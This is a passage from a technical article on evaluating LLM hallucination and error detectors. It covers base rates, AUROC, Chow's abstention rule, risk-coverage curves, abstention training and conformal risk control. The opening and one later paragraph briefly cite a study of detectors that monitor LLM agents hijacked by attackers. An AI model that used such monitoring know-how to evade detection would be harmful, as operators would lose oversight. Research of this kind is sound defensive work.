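The formulas also assume that recall and FPR stay the same when the base rate changes, which may not be true. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that several detectors of agents under an attacker's control raised more false alarms on harmless cases designed to be hard than on ordinary ones. According to the paper, precision therefore depends as much on the mix of harmless cases as on how rare attacks are. The same could happen with error flags. If a chatbot's users start asking about obscure court cases, a probe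 that tends to flag obscure details will have a higher FPR, even if the answers are as accurate as before.

### Why benchmarks with many errors make precision look high

Test sets usually contain a far higher share of errors than real traffic. Obeso and colleagues balanced their trivia test so that half of the answers were wrong. The LoRA probe caught 95% of the errors and flagged 10% of the correct answers, so 90% of the answers it flagged were wrong. If 5% of all answers were wrong, the same detection and false positive rates would mean that 33% of flagged answers were wrong.

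Their trial of refusals on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, is a more extreme case. Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 76.1% of the questions and got 27.9% of those right. With the probe at a threshold of 0.5, it attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% of those right. These figures imply that the probe stopped about 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the correct ones. About 80% of the answers it stopped were still wrong, because 72% of the model's answers were wrong without the probe. If only 5% had been wrong, about 7% of the stopped answers would have been wrong at the same rates.

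Some papers report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Unlike AUROC, it rises with the base rate, and random guessing scores about the base rate itself. A high AUPRC can therefore be misleading when errors are common. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) tests detectors on models that answer questions about medical images, with hallucination rates between 44% and 77%. On one model, a detector called RadFlag had an AUPRC of 0.73, but random guessing would have scored about 0.77 because 76.5% of that model's answers were hallucinated. RadFlag's AUROC of 0.37 was also worse than guessing.

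*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) divides AUPRC by the base rate, so that guessing scores 1. On this measure, RadFlag would score 0.95. Gupta and Buscaldi's network has an AUPRC of only 0.33 for the beginnings of false passages, but it would score about 14 because the base rate is 2.4%.

AUROC also depends on the choice of test items. Min and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90 for their largest detector of wrong tokens, but they calculate these only on solutions that contain an error. The figures therefore exclude false flags in fully correct solutions, which make up most of a good model's answers.

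### Estimating recall from an AUROC

Many papers report an AUROC but no operating point. A developer can still estimate one by assuming a distribution for the scores, usually one normal distribution (bell curve) for correct items and another for wrong items.

Beam illustrates this with height. Men in the example average 178.4 cm and women 164.7 cm, with standard deviations of 7.6 and 7.1 cm. If height is the score and men are the group to detect, the AUROC is 0.906, so the LoRA probe separates wrong entities from correct ones about as well as height separates men from women. A cutoff of 171 cm picks out about 83% of the men and 19% of the women. Raising the cutoff to about 174 cm lowers those shares to about 73% of the men and 10% of the women.

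The simplest version gives both curves a standard deviation of 1 and places their centres a distance *d* apart. Let Φ(*x*) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The difference between a random wrong score and a random correct score is then normal, with mean *d* and standard deviation √2, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{recall} = \Phi(d - z), \qquad z = \Phi^{-1}(1 - \text{FPR})$$

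For an FPR of 10%, *z* is 1.28. An AUROC of 0.905 means that *d*/√2 is 1.31 and *d* is 1.85. Recall is then Φ(0.57), or 72%, which is what Obeso and colleagues measured. The raw scores needn't be normally distributed. Rescaling them without changing their order leaves recall and FPR unchanged, so the calculation holds if some such rescaling would give two normal curves of equal width.

The table compares the formula's predictions with more of their results.

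| Score | Model and test | AUROC | Predicted recall at 10% FPR | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA probe | Llama 70B, LongFact | 0.905 | 72% | 72% |
| LoRA probe | Llama 70B, LongFact++ | 0.927 | 78% | 78% |
| Perplexity | Llama 70B, LongFact | 0.706 | 30% | 30% |
| Linear probe | Llama 70B, LongFact | 0.867 | 61% | 65% |
| Linear probe | Llama 70B, MATH | 0.864 | 61% | 69% |
| Semantic entropy | Llama 70B, LongFact | 0.714 | 31% | 39% |
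| Perplexity | Llama 8B, MATH | 0.714 | 32% | 16% |

The formula is very accurate for the LoRA probes on long text, and it also works at other thresholds. Gupta and Buscaldi's precision and recall for the beginnings of false passages imply an FPR of about 2%. At that rate, the formula predicts a recall of 41%, and they measured 39%. One of the detectors of hijacked agents had an AUROC of 0.879 and a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. If 2% of cases are attacks, the formula predicts 12.7 false alerts for every true one, and the paper reports 12.2.

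The formula fails in the last two rows, where the AUROCs are almost identical but one score catches more than twice as many errors as the other. Semantic entropy probably does better than predicted because it can take only a limited number of values with ten samples. When the samples disagree widely, the model is usually guessing, so the highest scores go to many errors and few correct items. The perplexity score on MATH does worse than predicted. It takes the highest value in the whole solution, so one surprising word can push a long correct solution to the top of the ranking, where the threshold is.

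More generally, the formula becomes unreliable when one group's scores are much more spread out than the other's, or when errors fall into distinct types. For example, the errors may include both wild guesses, which score high, and confident mistakes, which score as low as correct answers. In such cases a developer needs the measured operating point.

The formula can also estimate an AUROC from an operating point. The SimpleQA trial's recall of 83% and FPR of 55% correspond to an AUROC of about 0.72, far below the 0.98 that the LoRA probe reached on trivia. A single operating point is weak evidence, and Obeso and colleagues trained the probe with a different setting for this trial. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the 0.98 comes from how they selected the trivia questions.

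### The price of fewer errors

Suppose a chatbot gives short answers with one claim each, and 5% of them are wrong. The operator wants at most 1% of the answers it shows users to be wrong, and the detector has an AUROC of 0.90. How many answers must the system refuse?

Under the normal model, *d* is 1.81. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and FPR, and the error rate among unflagged answers falls to 1% when recall is 85% and FPR is 22%. The system then refuses 2,506 of every 10,000 answers, or about a quarter. Of these, 425 are wrong and 2,081, about five in six, are correct. It shows users the other 7,494, of which 75 are wrong.

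Most of those refusals come from the last part of the improvement. Halving the error rate to 2.5% would require refusing only about 7% of answers, three in five of them correct. The detector gives the remaining errors scores much like those of correct answers, so the system has to refuse many correct answers to remove each error.

The table shows the refusals needed to get from 5% to 1% with other detectors.

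| AUROC | Answers refused | Share of refused answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 93% | 95% |
| 0.80 | 60% | 92% |
| 0.90 | 25% | 83% |
| 0.95 | 12% | 65% |
| 0.98 | 6% | 34% |
| 1.00 | 4% | 0% |

Raising the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the refusals needed to cut errors from 5% to 1%. Below 0.80, refusing is hardly a workable way to reach that target. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, built a detector that needs almost no computation. They averaged the difference between a model's activations for correct and wrong answers to 50 labelled questions, then scored new answers by how far they lay in that direction. The detector's AUROC was 0.693, clearly better than the 0.578 for the answer's log-probability, but a system using it would have to refuse about 94% of its answers to reach the 1% target.

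The figures in the top rows are rough because they depend on the far ends of the two curves, where the normal model is least reliable. A low-AUROC detector can still be useful for lower-stakes actions, such as choosing which answers to check first. The right threshold also depends on how much harm a wrong answer and a needless refusal each do.

### False alarms in long answers

The example above assumed one claim per answer. A long answer gives the detector many chances to raise a false alarm. If an answer contains *n* correct entities and the detector flags each one independently with probability *f*, the chance of at least one false flag is

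$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

With 30 correct entities and an FPR of 10%, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. A system that refuses any answer containing a flag would refuse nearly every faultless answer of this length. The lawyer's answer has 39 correct entities and one false date. At this FPR, the lawyer can expect about four false flags, and the system has a 72% chance of flagging the date.

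To keep false alarms to 5% of faultless answers, the operator would need

$$f = 1 - 0.95^{1/30} \approx 0.0017$$

or an FPR of about 0.17% per entity. At that FPR, the normal model predicts that a probe with an AUROC of 0.905 would catch only about 14% of the wrong entities. No one should rely on the exact figure, since it comes from the extreme end of the curve, but recall would clearly be far below 72%.

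In practice the flags are not independent. The probe may give high scores to many correct entities in an answer on an obscure topic, while an answer on a familiar topic gets no flags. The average stays at three false flags per answer, but fewer answers contain any.

A simple extension of the normal model shows the size of the effect. If half of the variation in the scores of correct entities comes from the answer as a whole and half from the individual entity, the share of faultless answers with at least one false flag at an FPR of 10% falls from 96% to about 58%. If all of the variation came from the answer as a whole, the share would fall to 10%. But the strict target of holding false alarms to 5% of faultless answers barely gets easier. With half of the variation shared, it still requires an FPR of about 0.3% per entity.

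Real errors also cluster. In Gupta and Buscaldi's test set, 265 tokens begin a false passage and 2,923 continue one, so the average false passage is 12 tokens long. Counting each token as a separate error would count one such passage twelve times. Treating 500 tokens as 500 independent chances of a false alarm would also be misleading, because neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores.

OpenAI's production figures fit this pattern, although they don't prove it. GPT-5's thinking version made about 7.5 claims per response, and 4.5% of them were wrong. If errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain at least one error. OpenAI's chart shows 4.8%, but it counts only responses with a major error, so minor errors account for some of the gap.

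A developer can avoid guessing about correlation by measuring the FPR on the unit that the system acts on. If one flag makes the system refuse a whole answer, the relevant FPR is the share of faultless answers with at least one flag. Obeso and colleagues measure this for mathematics by scoring each solution by its highest-scoring token. Their 10% FPR on MATH means that the detector flags 10% of correct solutions, however long they are. On long factual text, their 10% FPR means that it flags one correct entity in ten. This per-entity FPR is the right measure if the system only marks or checks the flagged entity, because a false flag then leads to an unneeded mark or lookup rather than a refusal of the whole answer.

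### One number for the model and the detector

AUROC also leaves out how accurate the model is. A developer choosing between two systems may prefer the one with the weaker detector if its model makes fewer errors in the first place. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose a measure that covers both, the area under the generalized risk coverage curve (AUGRC). The curve plots joint risk against coverage as the threshold changes, so the area is the average joint risk over all levels of coverage. With *acc* for the share of answers that are correct before any refusals,

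$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot acc\,(1-acc) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-acc)^2$$

The formula follows from drawing two answers at random. Suppose the system uses the first answer's error score as the threshold and gives the second answer only if its score is lower. AUGRC is the probability that the system gives the second answer and it is wrong. Both answers are wrong with probability (1 − *acc*)², and the second has the lower score in half of those cases. The first is correct and the second is wrong with probability *acc*(1 − *acc*), and the second then has the lower score with probability 1 − AUROC. Adding the two cases gives the formula. Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC as the probability that two random answers are either both wrong or ranked in the wrong order, but that probability is twice the formula's value.

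For a model that is 95% accurate and a detector with an AUROC of 0.90, the first term is 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.00475 and the second is 0.00125. Their sum, the AUGRC, is 0.006, so the system answers 0.6% of questions wrongly, averaged over all levels of coverage. Random scores would give 2.5% and a perfect detector 0.125%. A model that is 98% accurate has a lower AUGRC, 0.41%, even with a weaker detector whose AUROC is 0.80.

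The more common measure is AURC, the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage. Traub and colleagues object that it gives too much weight to errors that the detector ranks as most trustworthy. At very low coverage the system gives few answers, so a single error makes selective risk very high. If 100 answers are ordered from most to least trustworthy, an error in first place counts 7.3 times as much as an error in 50th place in AURC, but only about twice as much in AUGRC. AUGRC weights an error in proportion to the number of coverage levels at which the system would give that answer.

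In a comparison of 13 confidence scores on six image-classification datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six. In one case, the system with the better AURC was less accurate and worse at ranking correct answers above errors. The other system had a worse AURC because a few of its most confident answers were wrong, on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled.

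The experiments used images, but automatic labellers of text also mark correct statements as hallucinated. If a detector rightly ranks such a statement as highly trustworthy, AURC penalizes the detector heavily for the labeller's mistake. AUGRC is therefore safer for comparing detectors on such data.

AUGRC still averages over levels of coverage that few operators would accept, including those where the system refuses nine questions in ten. Traub and colleagues intend it for comparing methods and suggest limiting the area to the relevant range when the application is known. Once an operator has chosen a threshold, the refusal rate and selective risk at that threshold are more direct measures of what users will see than any area under a curve.

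## When should a flag make the system decline to answer?

A system should decline to answer when answering would probably do more harm than saying nothing. C. K. Chow turned this comparison into a rule in a 1957 paper on machines that recognize printed characters, and examined the resulting trade-off between errors and refusals in 1970.

### Chow's rule

The rule measures every cost against a correct answer, which costs nothing. Let an error cost *C*ₑ and a refusal *C*ᵣ, and let *p* be the probability that the answer is wrong. Answering has an expected cost of *p* × *C*ₑ, and refusing costs *C*ᵣ whatever the answer would have been. The system should therefore answer only if

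$$p\,C_e < C_r, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

If a false date in the lawyer's answer does 20 times as much damage as a missing one, the system should give the date only if the chance of error is below 5%. If a false date did only twice as much damage, the limit would be 50%, and if the two were equally bad, the system should always answer.

Some tests of language models score a correct answer as 1 point, a refusal as 0 and an error as −*L*. Compared with a correct answer, a refusal loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + *L*, so the limit on *p* is 1/(1 + *L*). The limit is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 25% for 3 points and 10% for 9 points.

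The rule needs a probability, and a detector's score may not be one. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had the open model Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 trivia questions and judge whether each answer was true. They treated its preference for "True" over "False" as the probability that the answer was right, and let the system answer only when this probability exceeded a threshold, which was 65% in one run and 85% in another. Over the two runs, the system answered 71.0% of the questions and got 35.7% of those wrong, which scored worse than refusing every question. After they rescaled the scores using 500 labelled answers, the system answered 20.2% of the questions, got 23.0% of those wrong, and scored slightly better than refusing every question. Rescaling didn't change the order of the answers, so the AUROC stayed at 0.779.

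### The risk-coverage curve

Chow's rule gives a single threshold for a given pair of penalties, one for a wrong answer and one for declining, while a risk-coverage curve shows the results of every possible threshold. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener developed the theory behind the curve in 2010, in work on classifiers that may decline to classify. The curve plots selective risk against coverage as the system gives the most trustworthy 1% of its answers, then the most trustworthy 2%, and so on.

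In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to state higher confidence in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. They tested it on questions that require combining several facts. If the model gives only the 10% of answers it is most confident in, 34.0% of them are wrong. The error rate rises to 36.8% if it gives the top 25% and to 42.8% if it gives the top 50%.

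A second version, rewarded only for correct answers, has a nearly flat curve. Its error rates at the same three points are 54.5%, 58.0% and 58.2%, so refusing nine questions in ten barely helps. The difference comes mostly from how the versions rank their answers. The second version's stated confidence averaged 1.00 on questions that all the trained versions got right and 0.98 on questions they all got wrong. The first version's averages were 0.89 and 0.52.

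The curve shows the average error rate among the answers given, whereas Chow's rule limits the risk of each answer. An operator who accepts answers with up to a 35% chance of error will usually see a much lower error rate, because most accepted answers have a lower chance of error than the limit allows. In one test by Terven and colleagues, a system with that limit got 16.2% of its answers wrong.

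The far left of a curve is based on very few answers. Luo and colleagues also set a target of 75% accuracy on a medical exam, where their models got 57% to 59% right without refusals. The version trained to rank its answers reached 78.9%, but answered only 3.0% of the test questions. A comparison version, trained for accurate confidence, passed the target on the questions used to set its threshold, then scored 72.2% on the test questions it answered. It answered only 1.4% of the 1,273 test questions, or about 18, and would have passed the target if one more of those answers had been correct, though Luo and colleagues treat the result as a failure.

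### Why real systems fall short of the ideal curve

An ideal detector would rank every correct answer above every wrong one. If a model gets a share *a* of questions right without refusals, the accuracy of its answers at coverage *c* would then be

$$\text{ideal accuracy}(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

If a model that is 80% accurate always declined to give its wrong answers before its right ones, it could answer 80% of questions without an error, or 90% of them with 88.9% accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the shortfall from this ideal the selective classification gap. In the earlier example of 100 answers, 80 of them correct, refusing the flagged ones left 72 correct out of 78, or 92.3%. The ideal accuracy when answering 78% of questions is 100%, so the gap is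 7.7 percentage points.

Rabanser and Papernot prove that five terms together are at least as large as the gap:

$$\Delta(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$$

The first source of error is questions whose answers nobody could reliably predict from the input, such as ambiguous ones. The second is the limits of the model, which may get a question wrong that a better model would answer correctly. The third is ranking error, when the detector ranks wrong answers above correct ones. The fourth is chance variation from measuring on a limited sample. The last includes imperfect training and differences between the test data and the questions users later ask.

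Rabanser and Papernot experimented mostly with images, but they also ran a small set of multiple-choice tests on Google's open Gemma 3 models. On a broad knowledge test, the gap averaged over all levels of coverage was 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. Ranking answers at random would give a gap of at most about 0.37, so the model's confidence was of little use on the noisiest questions. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the difference to ambiguity, but they sorted the questions by how far people and models agreed, and difficulty also reduces agreement.

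The causes overlap, so an operator can't simply add them up. For example, a larger model makes fewer errors and often ranks its answers better too. According to the analysis, rescaling the scores rarely narrows the gap. It can turn them into usable probabilities, as it did for Terven and colleagues, but if the order of the answers stays the same, so does the curve. Temperature scaling, a common method, can change the order slightly, but in the Gemma test it left the gap about as large as before. Combining five fine-tuned copies of the model reduced the gap.

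To narrow the gap, a detector usually needs information that the old score lacked. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) asked models to check their own multiple-choice answers. On science questions, Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC was 0.555 using the average log-probability of an answer's tokens and 0.886 using the self-check. On questions built around common misconceptions, the gain was smaller, from 0.593 to 0.667, and the small model TinyLlama's AUROC fell from 0.562 to 0.363, which is worse than chance. On those questions, adding up the log-probabilities was often the better choice, and it needs no second pass. A developer should therefore compare an extra check with these simpler scores on the system's own questions before adopting it.

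### Stopping at the first flagged token

In Obeso and colleagues' SimpleQA trial, the system stopped and replied that it did not know as soon as any token's score passed the threshold. The scores came from a LoRA probe trained with the penalty that keeps the model's behaviour close to the original.

Without monitoring, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 76% of the questions and got under 30% of those right. The table gives the results for all five models at a threshold of 0.5, as answers per 1,000 questions.

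| Model | Correct answers, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after | Correct answers lost | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 212 → 96 | 549 → 95 | 55% | 83% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 55 → 29 | 240 → 47 | 48% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 → 21 | 544 → 71 | 61% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 → 11 | 81 → 11 | 46% | 86% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44 → 13 | 750 → 99 | 71% | 87% |

The probe removed at least 80% of the errors in every model, but it also removed about half or more of the correct answers. With the probe, Qwen-2.5-7B still gave nearly eight wrong answers for every correct one.

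Whether removing wrong answers justifies losing some correct ones depends on the penalty for an error. For Llama-3.3-70B, the probe removed 454 wrong answers and 116 correct ones, so using it scores better than answering every question if the penalty is more than about 0.26 points. But half of the remaining answers are wrong, so if the penalty is more than about 1 point, refusing every question scores better than using the probe at this threshold. The probe is the best of the three options only between those two penalties. A stricter threshold would extend that range but remove even more correct answers.

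These questions are unusually hard for the models, so the refusal rates are a poor guide to how often a system would refuse in ordinary traffic. With a more accurate model, a larger share of the refused answers would be correct.

### Training a model to abstain

A developer can also train the model to reply "I don't know". TruthRL, one such method, gives the model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for an error. By Chow's rule, a model with accurate confidence estimates would then answer whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong.

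Comparing such a model with a threshold is tricky because the two usually refuse different numbers of questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, solve this by adjusting the threshold until both systems have the same coverage. They then split selective risk into parts:

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

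Here *r*₀ is the error rate of the original model without refusals. *G*ₐₙₛ is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of answers given. *G*_dis is the share of refused questions that the original model would have got wrong. If a system refuses every flagged answer, this share is the precision of its flags.

In the example of 100 answers, *r*₀ is 0.20, *c* is 0.78 and *G*_dis is 14/22. A threshold doesn't change any answers, so *G*ₐₙₛ is zero. The formula then gives a selective risk of 0.256 − 0.179 = 0.077, the same 7.7% found earlier. If training also corrected two of the six remaining errors, *G*ₐₙₛ would be 2/78 and the risk would fall to 5.1%.

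Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. Of the questions that TruthRL's models refused, the original models would have got 84.3% wrong. A threshold on semantic entropy chose refusals about as well, at 84.6%, while a threshold on plain token probability reached only 59.5%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from *G*ₐₙₛ, which averaged 5.1 percentage points because training had made the models better at answering.

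They therefore trained the same models for accuracy alone and added a probe with a threshold. The table shows the average error rate among the answers given, with coverage matched within each row.

| Abstention training | Trained model | Original model with a probe | Accuracy-trained model with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (no reward for refusing) | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
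| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

A threshold clearly beats R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model on examples of refusals, and UCPO, a newer reinforcement-learning method. The comparison with TruthRL is closer to a tie. The accuracy-trained model with a probe had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, but its average advantage came entirely from one model, Qwen3-8B, and it was 0.3 points worse on the other two.

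The better argument for a threshold is that an operator can change it in seconds, while a trained model has one refusal rate. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL's models with refusal rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, coverage varied by less than five points in eight of nine settings. A threshold on top of a model trained to refuse can add refusals but can't recover an answer that the model declined to give.

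Terven and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They trained a separate selector to judge Qwen3-14B's answers and compared it with versions of the model that had learned to refuse through reinforcement learning. On trivia, the selector answered 30.9% of questions with 14.5% wrong, while the best-scoring reinforcement-learning version answered 27.6% with 22.1% wrong. This doesn't rule out such training, because those runs used only 504 questions and the selector used 2,000.

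Both approaches did poorly on a second dataset, NQ-Open, which consists of questions that people had typed into Google. The selector answered 9.5% of them and got 43.0% of those wrong. Every method, including the selector, scored below zero, which is the score for refusing every question. Terven and colleagues had fitted the probabilities on trivia and did not refit them for NQ-Open. Their automatic grader also rejected some correct answers, but the selector's score did not rise above zero when they corrected the mistakes they found by hand.

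### Why models guess in the first place

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares models to students who guess on hard exam questions. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. With no penalty for errors, the limit in Chow's rule is 100%, so always answering is the best strategy. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, which is right about once in 365 tries, scores better on average than "I don't know".

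Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) developed their argument in a later journal article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, and found that the vast majority of popular tests grade this way. Developers use the scores to choose data, training methods and models, so a change that replaces wrong answers with refusals looks useless, and one that also loses a few correct answers looks harmful. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors.

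Kalai and colleagues tested a simple form of refusal on four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether the answers agreed. If they did not, the system abstained. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the instructions stated the penalty for errors and the score included it, the method scored higher than answering without the check. The instructions alone did not eliminate overconfidence. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than refusing every question.

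More recent models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The lowest rates in autumn 2026 were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort.

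Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but a lower net score than Carbon, 46 against 54. The net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so these figures imply that Fable answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, or roughly seven in ten of the questions it didn't get right. Carbon's figures imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Fable therefore scores higher if wrong answers carry no penalty, but Carbon overtakes it once the penalty exceeds about half a point. Operators need to know how large that penalty should be when they choose a model, just as they do when they choose a threshold.

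### Refusing the answer, omitting a claim or hedging

Nearly all of these experiments used short answers, where withholding the claim means withholding the whole answer. In a long answer, the system can apply Chow's rule to each claim separately.

If a probe with a recall of 72% and an FPR of 10% checks answers like the lawyer's, where one entity in 40 is wrong, about 16% of the entities it flags will be wrong. Omitting them makes sense if an error is more than about 6 times as bad as an omission. Only 0.8% of the unflagged entities will be wrong, so omitting those too, which amounts to refusing the whole answer, makes sense only if an error is more than about 126 times as bad. Between those two thresholds, the system should drop the flagged details and keep the rest.

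This calculation treats each entity as separate, but some depend on others. If the next sentence of the lawyer's answer counts an appeal deadline from the false date, removing the date leaves the wrong deadline in place. When later steps depend on a doubtful one, as in a calculation or a dosing schedule, the system may have to withhold everything that follows. The system also needs to disclose what it omits, because the lawyer may otherwise take the shortened history as complete. The next section covers conformal calibration, which includes methods that remove claims until a guaranteed error rate is met.

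Hedging keeps the claim but tells the reader to doubt it. Suppose a plain error costs 9 points and a plain correct answer earns 1. If a hedge reduces the cost of an error to 3 points and the value of a correct answer to 0.7, the best choice depends on the probability of error as follows:

- Below about 5%, state the claim plainly.
- Between about 5% and 19%, hedge.
- Above about 19%, omit it.

The lawyer's flagged date has a 16% chance of error, so the system would hedge it. A system that could only state or omit the date would omit it, because it states only claims with less than a 10% chance of error. But hedging is the best choice in this middle range only if readers act on the hedge. If the lawyer copies "probably March 2004" into a brief as "March 2004" and the date is wrong, the penalty is still 9 points. The experiments on highlights and confidence marks described earlier give little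 reason to expect other readers to take more notice of the hedge.

Training does little to encourage either of the milder options. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for expressing doubt, leaving out a dubious detail or asking for clarification. Obeso and colleagues noticed, in a few examples, that some LoRA probes trained with little restraint made the model more likely to express uncertainty, but they did not measure the effect.

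### Do refusals fall on the questions that matter most?

People often turn to a chatbot for questions they can't easily answer. If the system refuses mainly those, it has a low error rate but withholds its most useful answers. Figures from Zhang and colleagues show this pattern of refusals. The TruthRL version of Qwen2.5-7B answered 73% of the questions in TriviaQA but only 20% of those in PopQA, which includes many about obscure subjects.

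But errors concentrate there too. Of the few PopQA questions that this model still answered, it got 29% wrong, compared with 16% on TriviaQA. Averaged over all the tests, the original models would have got about 84% of the refused questions wrong, so most users who met a refusal would otherwise have received a wrong answer, and they were also the users least able to notice the error.

Chow's rule can account for the value of hard questions. If a correct answer to an obscure question is worth more, declining to answer loses more, so the system should accept a higher risk of error. If the user also cannot check the answer, an error does more harm, which lowers the acceptable risk again. A single threshold for all questions reflects neither effect, so an operator who knows that some topics matter more should set separate thresholds for them.

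Better signals could prevent some mistaken refusals. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how ten open models decide whether to answer or abstain, using answerable and unanswerable questions. The models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, although their activations contained signs that no answer was available. A small classifier that read the parts of the network involved in the decision was more accurate overall than the models' own preferences and made 2.5 times fewer needless refusals. This gain may not carry over to error flags, which have to detect wrong answers rather than unanswerable questions.

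The objection is hardest to answer when the system refuses almost everything. In the medical test, it answered only 3% of the questions under a 75% accuracy target, which would be of little use to a doctor. If a search or a colleague can settle the question with fewer drawbacks than a refusal, then under Chow's rule the system should act on the flag even at a lower risk of error, and the user may still get an answer.

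## Can conformal calibration guarantee an error rate?

Conformal calibration can use labelled examples to choose a threshold that provably keeps the error rate on new questions at or below a chosen target. However, the usual version limits joint risk, which is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly, rather than the share of given answers that are wrong. The guarantee also holds only while new questions and their scores behave like those in the calibration set.

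Without a conformal method, a threshold can meet a target on its calibration set and miss it afterwards, as happened to one of Luo and colleagues' models on the medical exam. The developer chose the threshold because it did well on the calibration questions, but part of that success was luck, which conformal methods allow for by leaving a margin.

### Exchangeability and the rule

The proof assumes only that the calibration questions and the next user's question are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Questions drawn independently from the same source satisfy this assumption. Suppose an operator has 500 labelled questions and a user asks one more. If all 501 are exchangeable, the new question is as likely to be the hardest as any other. The proof doesn't require the model to be accurate or its scores to be true probabilities.

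Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues developed, turns this into a rule for choosing a threshold. The loss for a question is 1 if the system gives a wrong answer, and 0 if it gives a correct one or refuses. The score here measures confidence, so the system answers when the score is at or above the threshold λ. Let *L*(λ) be the average loss on the *n* calibration questions and α the target. The rule picks the lowest λ for which

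$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,L(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

If the system answers *k* calibration questions wrongly, the left side is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1). With 500 questions and a target of 5%, *k* + 1 can be at most 25.05, so the system may give at most 24 wrong answers. The operator lowers the threshold until one more step would let a 25th wrong answer through. Keeping the measured rate at 5% would allow 25. The extra 1 counts the new question as an error, because nobody has checked it.

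To see why this works, suppose someone had checked the new answer too. The operator could then pick the lowest threshold at which the system answers at most 5% of all 501 questions wrongly. This choice treats the 501 questions alike, so by exchangeability the chance of a wrong answer to the new one is at most 5%. The real rule counts the new question as an error, so its threshold is never lower than this one. Raising the threshold can only turn answers into refusals, so the real system's chance of answering the new question wrongly is also at most 5%.

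Even with no errors, the left side is 1/(*n* + 1), so a 5% target needs at least 19 calibration questions and a 1% target needs at least 99. With fewer, the system has to refuse every question.

### Using agreement between answers

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied the rule to Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023. The model answered each question once with its most probable wording and ten more times with some randomness. The model then compared each of these ten answers with the first, and the score was the number that matched. If seven of the ten repeat "March 2004", the lawyer's date scores 7, and the system gives that date only if the threshold is 7 or lower.

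Another version, the expected match count, takes less compute. It is computed by asking the model once how many of the ten agree and averaging the possible replies, weighted by their probabilities. The baseline score was the log-probability of the first answer.

The experiments used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 4,000 puzzles from Temporal Sequences, which asks when a person could have visited a place, given a list of sightings. The model's answers to the puzzles were often long. The table shows results for the largest calibration sets, 3,200 puzzles and 800 trivia questions. Each cell gives the share of questions refused, the joint risk, and the selective risk, which is the joint risk divided by coverage.

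| Test and target | Match count | Expected match count | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, 5% | 41% / 1.5% / 2.5% | 33% / 3.5% / 5.2% | 61% / 3.8% / 9.8% |
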